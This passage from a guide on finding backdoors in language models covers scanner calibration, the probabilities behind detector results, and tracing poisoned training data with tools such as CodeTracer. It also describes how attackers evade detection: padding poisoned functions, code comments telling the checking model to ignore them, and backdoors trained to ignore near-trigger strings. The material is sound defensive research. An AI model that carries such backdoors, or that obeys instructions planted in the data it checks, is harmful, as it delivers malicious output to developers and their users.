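| Yelp restaurant reviews | 85.0% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Amazon product reviews | 77.5% | 12.8% | 7.6% |

The backdoor survived on the kind of review the attacker had poisoned but mostly stopped working on other kinds. Anyone who tested only on Yelp would think they had removed it. Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.6% to 88.5% with the larger dataset.

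A developer who has only API access can vary the inputs and look for strings that recur in the outputs. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025) describes FreqRank, a tool that inserts extra snippets into each input, collects the model's outputs and ranks the suspicious strings in them. A person then decides whether any of these strings is malicious. If one is, FreqRank finds the inputs that produced it and ranks the strings they contain to find the likely trigger. This can work only if some of the inputs already contain the trigger. The provider may replace the model at any time, so the developer should note the version and repeat the test when it changes.

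### Calibrating the pipeline

A threshold from a paper may not suit the developer's own model, as CLIBE's did not when it flagged every clean model in a later comparison. It is safer to set the threshold using models known to be clean that share the suspect's base model, size and training procedure. If the suspect is also clean, and differs from *n* such models only by chance, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes top is therefore

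1/(*n* + 1)

A developer who flags any suspect model that scores higher than all 19 clean models accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Lowering that risk to 1% requires 99 clean models.

Models used for calibration don't have to be good enough to release, so a developer can train them on a small trusted dataset. Raghuram and colleagues object that a developer who has a known clean model could simply use it instead of the suspect one. That is true if the clean model does the job equally well, but a model trained only for calibration may not.

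Without this step, a scanner may be useless for clearing models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner identified all three backdoors but also labelled all five clean models "suspicious", so a human would have to review every one. Five models is a small sample, but the result implies a true false-alarm rate of at least 55%, at one-sided 95% confidence. An earlier version of the scanner had raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of writing data as text. The paper warns that the test models are not independent validation data, because they were used in developing the scanner's rules. For the same reason, a developer who adjusts a threshold should test it on clean models that were not used to set it.

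Running the pipeline on clean models shows how often it raises false alarms. The developer can also plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy to see whether the pipeline catches it. The backdoor could, for example, make the model give a fixed, innocuous reply. A colleague chooses the trigger and keeps it secret while the developer runs every step. The developer keeps the copy offline and deletes it afterwards. A developer who only wants to test the scanner can use the models Hughes and colleagues have released.

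A miss is very informative because it usually points to something the developer can fix. The stop-word list may have removed part of the trigger, or the last step may have inserted it in the wrong place. A success shows only that the steps work together and can find that kind of backdoor, trained in that way. Yan and colleagues found that detectors did worse on backdoors planted with either more aggressive or more conservative training than the default, so it is worth planting several with different training intensities. Even if the pipeline finds ten out of ten, the true detection rate for backdoors like those could be as low as 74%. The test doesn't show whether the pipeline can find a backdoor with a different kind of trigger, such as a writing style.

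### From a result to a probability

Suppose a detector catches 81% of backdoored models and clears 96% of clean ones, as PICCOLO did on TrojAI's sentiment models. Suppose also that 1% of the models a developer might download have a backdoor. This 1% is the prior, the probability before any test, and here it is only an assumption. Among 10,000 models, the developer should expect:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
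|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Clean | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| All models | 477 | 9,523 | 10,000 |

So a flagged model has a backdoor in 81 cases out of 477, or 17%. A cleared model has one in 19 cases out of 9,523, or 0.2%. In general, if *π* is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the two probabilities are

P(backdoor | flagged) = *πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*]

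P(backdoor | cleared) = *π*(1 − *d*) / [*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*)]

The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Backdoored if flagged | Backdoored if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 17% |

The bottom row matches a benchmark in which half the models have backdoors. Nearly every model flagged there has a backdoor, but if backdoors are rare among downloaded models, most of those the same detector flags would be clean.

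These figures assume that the detector catches 81% of the backdoors that attackers actually plant. If it cannot detect the attack used, it flags backdoored models at the same 4% rate as clean ones, so the probability of a backdoor stays at 1% whether the detector flags the model or clears it. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect has to average over the possibilities. If half of all attacks are of kinds the detector cannot detect, its overall detection rate is 42.5%, and a cleared model has a 0.6% chance of a backdoor, three times the figure above.

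A check can miss nearly all signs of a backdoor without the developer noticing. In the test where only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, that text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 texts with their own method, it ranked second, between two meaningless texts made up of arithmetic or digits. A developer who read the texts in no particular order would probably have passed over it.

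The false alarm rate may also be uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but if its true false alarm rate is *a*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 is (1 − *a*)¹³. That chance only falls to 5% when *a* reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

so the 21% limit mentioned earlier is a one-sided 95% bound. The uncertainty matters a great deal for a flagged model. With a detection rate of 88% and a 1% prior, a flag would mean a 4% chance of a backdoor if the false alarm rate were 21%, and near certainty if it were zero. To show that the rate is below 4%, a developer would need 74 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 1%, they would need 299.

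### What to do with a flagged model

Since most flags may be false alarms, the developer should confirm the backdoor before acting on it. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 17% to 81%, assuming the two detectors make mistakes independently. But their mistakes may be correlated. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Two detectors could both mistake this shortcut for a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

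A working trigger is better evidence than a second flag. The developer should look for a string that changes the suspect model's answers on new clean inputs, has little effect on the control, and has no ordinary meaning that would explain the change. If the string also appears in a cluster of training examples from one source, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

For a classifier with a known trigger, tracing the poison is mostly a text search, which should include words similar in meaning to those in the trigger. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiments with the trigger "tell me seriously", the attack success rate was 97.5% when "earnestly" replaced the last word, 90.7% with "sincerely", and only 16.3% with "solemnly". If other words also activate the backdoor, the attacker may have used more than one wording.

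Tracing is harder when a model writes malicious text and nobody knows the trigger. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built CodeTracer for models that complete computer code. It starts from a user's report of one malicious completion:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) reads the prompt and the completion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the unsafe behaviour and the forms it could take.
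2. A smaller model converts the malicious code, and every function in the training files, into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. The language model compares each of those files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The second step scores a training file *d*, made up of functions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, by

*H*(*ĉ*, *d*) = max over *i* of sim(*f*(*ĉ*), *f*(*d*ᵢ))

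where *ĉ* is the malicious code, *f* converts code to numbers and sim is cosine similarity. Taking the maximum rather than the average means that an attacker can't hide a poisoned function by surrounding it with harmless ones.

In most of the tests, 20 of about 80,000 files were poisoned. CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poison across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. Gao and colleagues also ran several methods that look for poison without a report of what the model did wrong. For one kind of insecure code, unsafe handling of web page templates, the results were:

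| Method | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|
| Static analysis, which checks code against known unsafe patterns | 47% to 100% |
| A language model looking for suspicious files | 62% to 89% |
| Clustering with K-means | 67% to 91% |
| CodeTracer | 0% to 3% |

CodeTracer starts from a bad completion, which narrows the search in a way that the earlier checks can't. This is another reason to keep the training data after release.

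CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. These made up less than 0.1% of the clean data, but in tests with 20 poisoned files, only about a fifth to just under half of the flagged files were poisoned. A developer can delete all the flagged files to clean the dataset, but needs to read them before accusing a contributor. Removing the flagged files reduced the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

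Gao and colleagues tried two attacks designed to evade CodeTracer. It missed 5% of the poison when the attacker padded the malicious functions with unrelated code, and 2% when comments in the code told the language model to ignore it. When they increased the clean data to 8 million files, it missed at most 2%. (Since it judges only 500 files, it can't find more than 500 poisoned ones from a single report unless the developer raises that limit.)

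Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer only on code completion and leave agents to future work. CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data, assumes the pretrained model was clean, and relies on somebody noticing the malicious completion and reporting it honestly. An attacker could file a false report to get good training data deleted, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review each report before acting on it.

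After removing the poisoned examples, the developer should retrain from the original base model, because fine-tuning the backdoored model further may leave the backdoor in place. They should then test the trigger and its variants again, since a small number of leftover poisoned examples can keep a backdoor working. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor from a finished model without harming its normal performance is an unsolved problem. Someone who has only the weights is usually better off finding another model.

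### What to do when nothing turns up

A clean result lowers the probability of the backdoors that the checks can find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that no method it tested could reliably detect poisoned code that has no explicit trigger. Methods based on hidden representations failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, and static analysis produced both false positives and false negatives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner may miss a backdoor that an attacker has trained to ignore strings that resemble the trigger but don't match it.

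Provenance (knowing where data and models came from) lowers the prior probability of a backdoor. Suppose good records justify a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%. A model that the detector clears then has a 0.02% chance of a backdoor. If the detector cannot detect the attack, the chance stays at 0.1%, which is ten times lower than without the records.

Official guidance puts much of its weight on provenance. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) comes from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), its advice on the data supply chain is to:

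- require provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party datasets;
- screen the data for malicious and inaccurate material;
- make vendors verify the integrity and lawful sourcing of what they supply.

A digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The file could already have contained poisoned examples when it was approved, because a contributor with a genuine account can submit them.

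The NSA and its partners have also issued guidance on the wider AI supply chain, including models, software and hardware as well as data. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that, under the guidance, organisations should quarantine outside data and test it before moving it into internal systems. That fits the order of checks above, where counting and reading come before training.

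In March 2025, NIST published a longer reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks on AI systems, including poisoning, and sets out common terms and ways to reduce the risks. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary. In a presentation on the subject, Vassilev said that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can cause failures, and that fine-tuning may be vulnerable too. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 0.001% is 1,000 documents.

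Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine careful data sourcing and provenance checks with input filtering during use and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. If a developer's checks found nothing, monitoring is also the most likely way to discover a missed backdoor. The developer should keep the data, hashes, thresholds and scan results for as long as the model is in use, so that they can trace any malicious answer that somebody reports and run a better detector on the same files if one appears.
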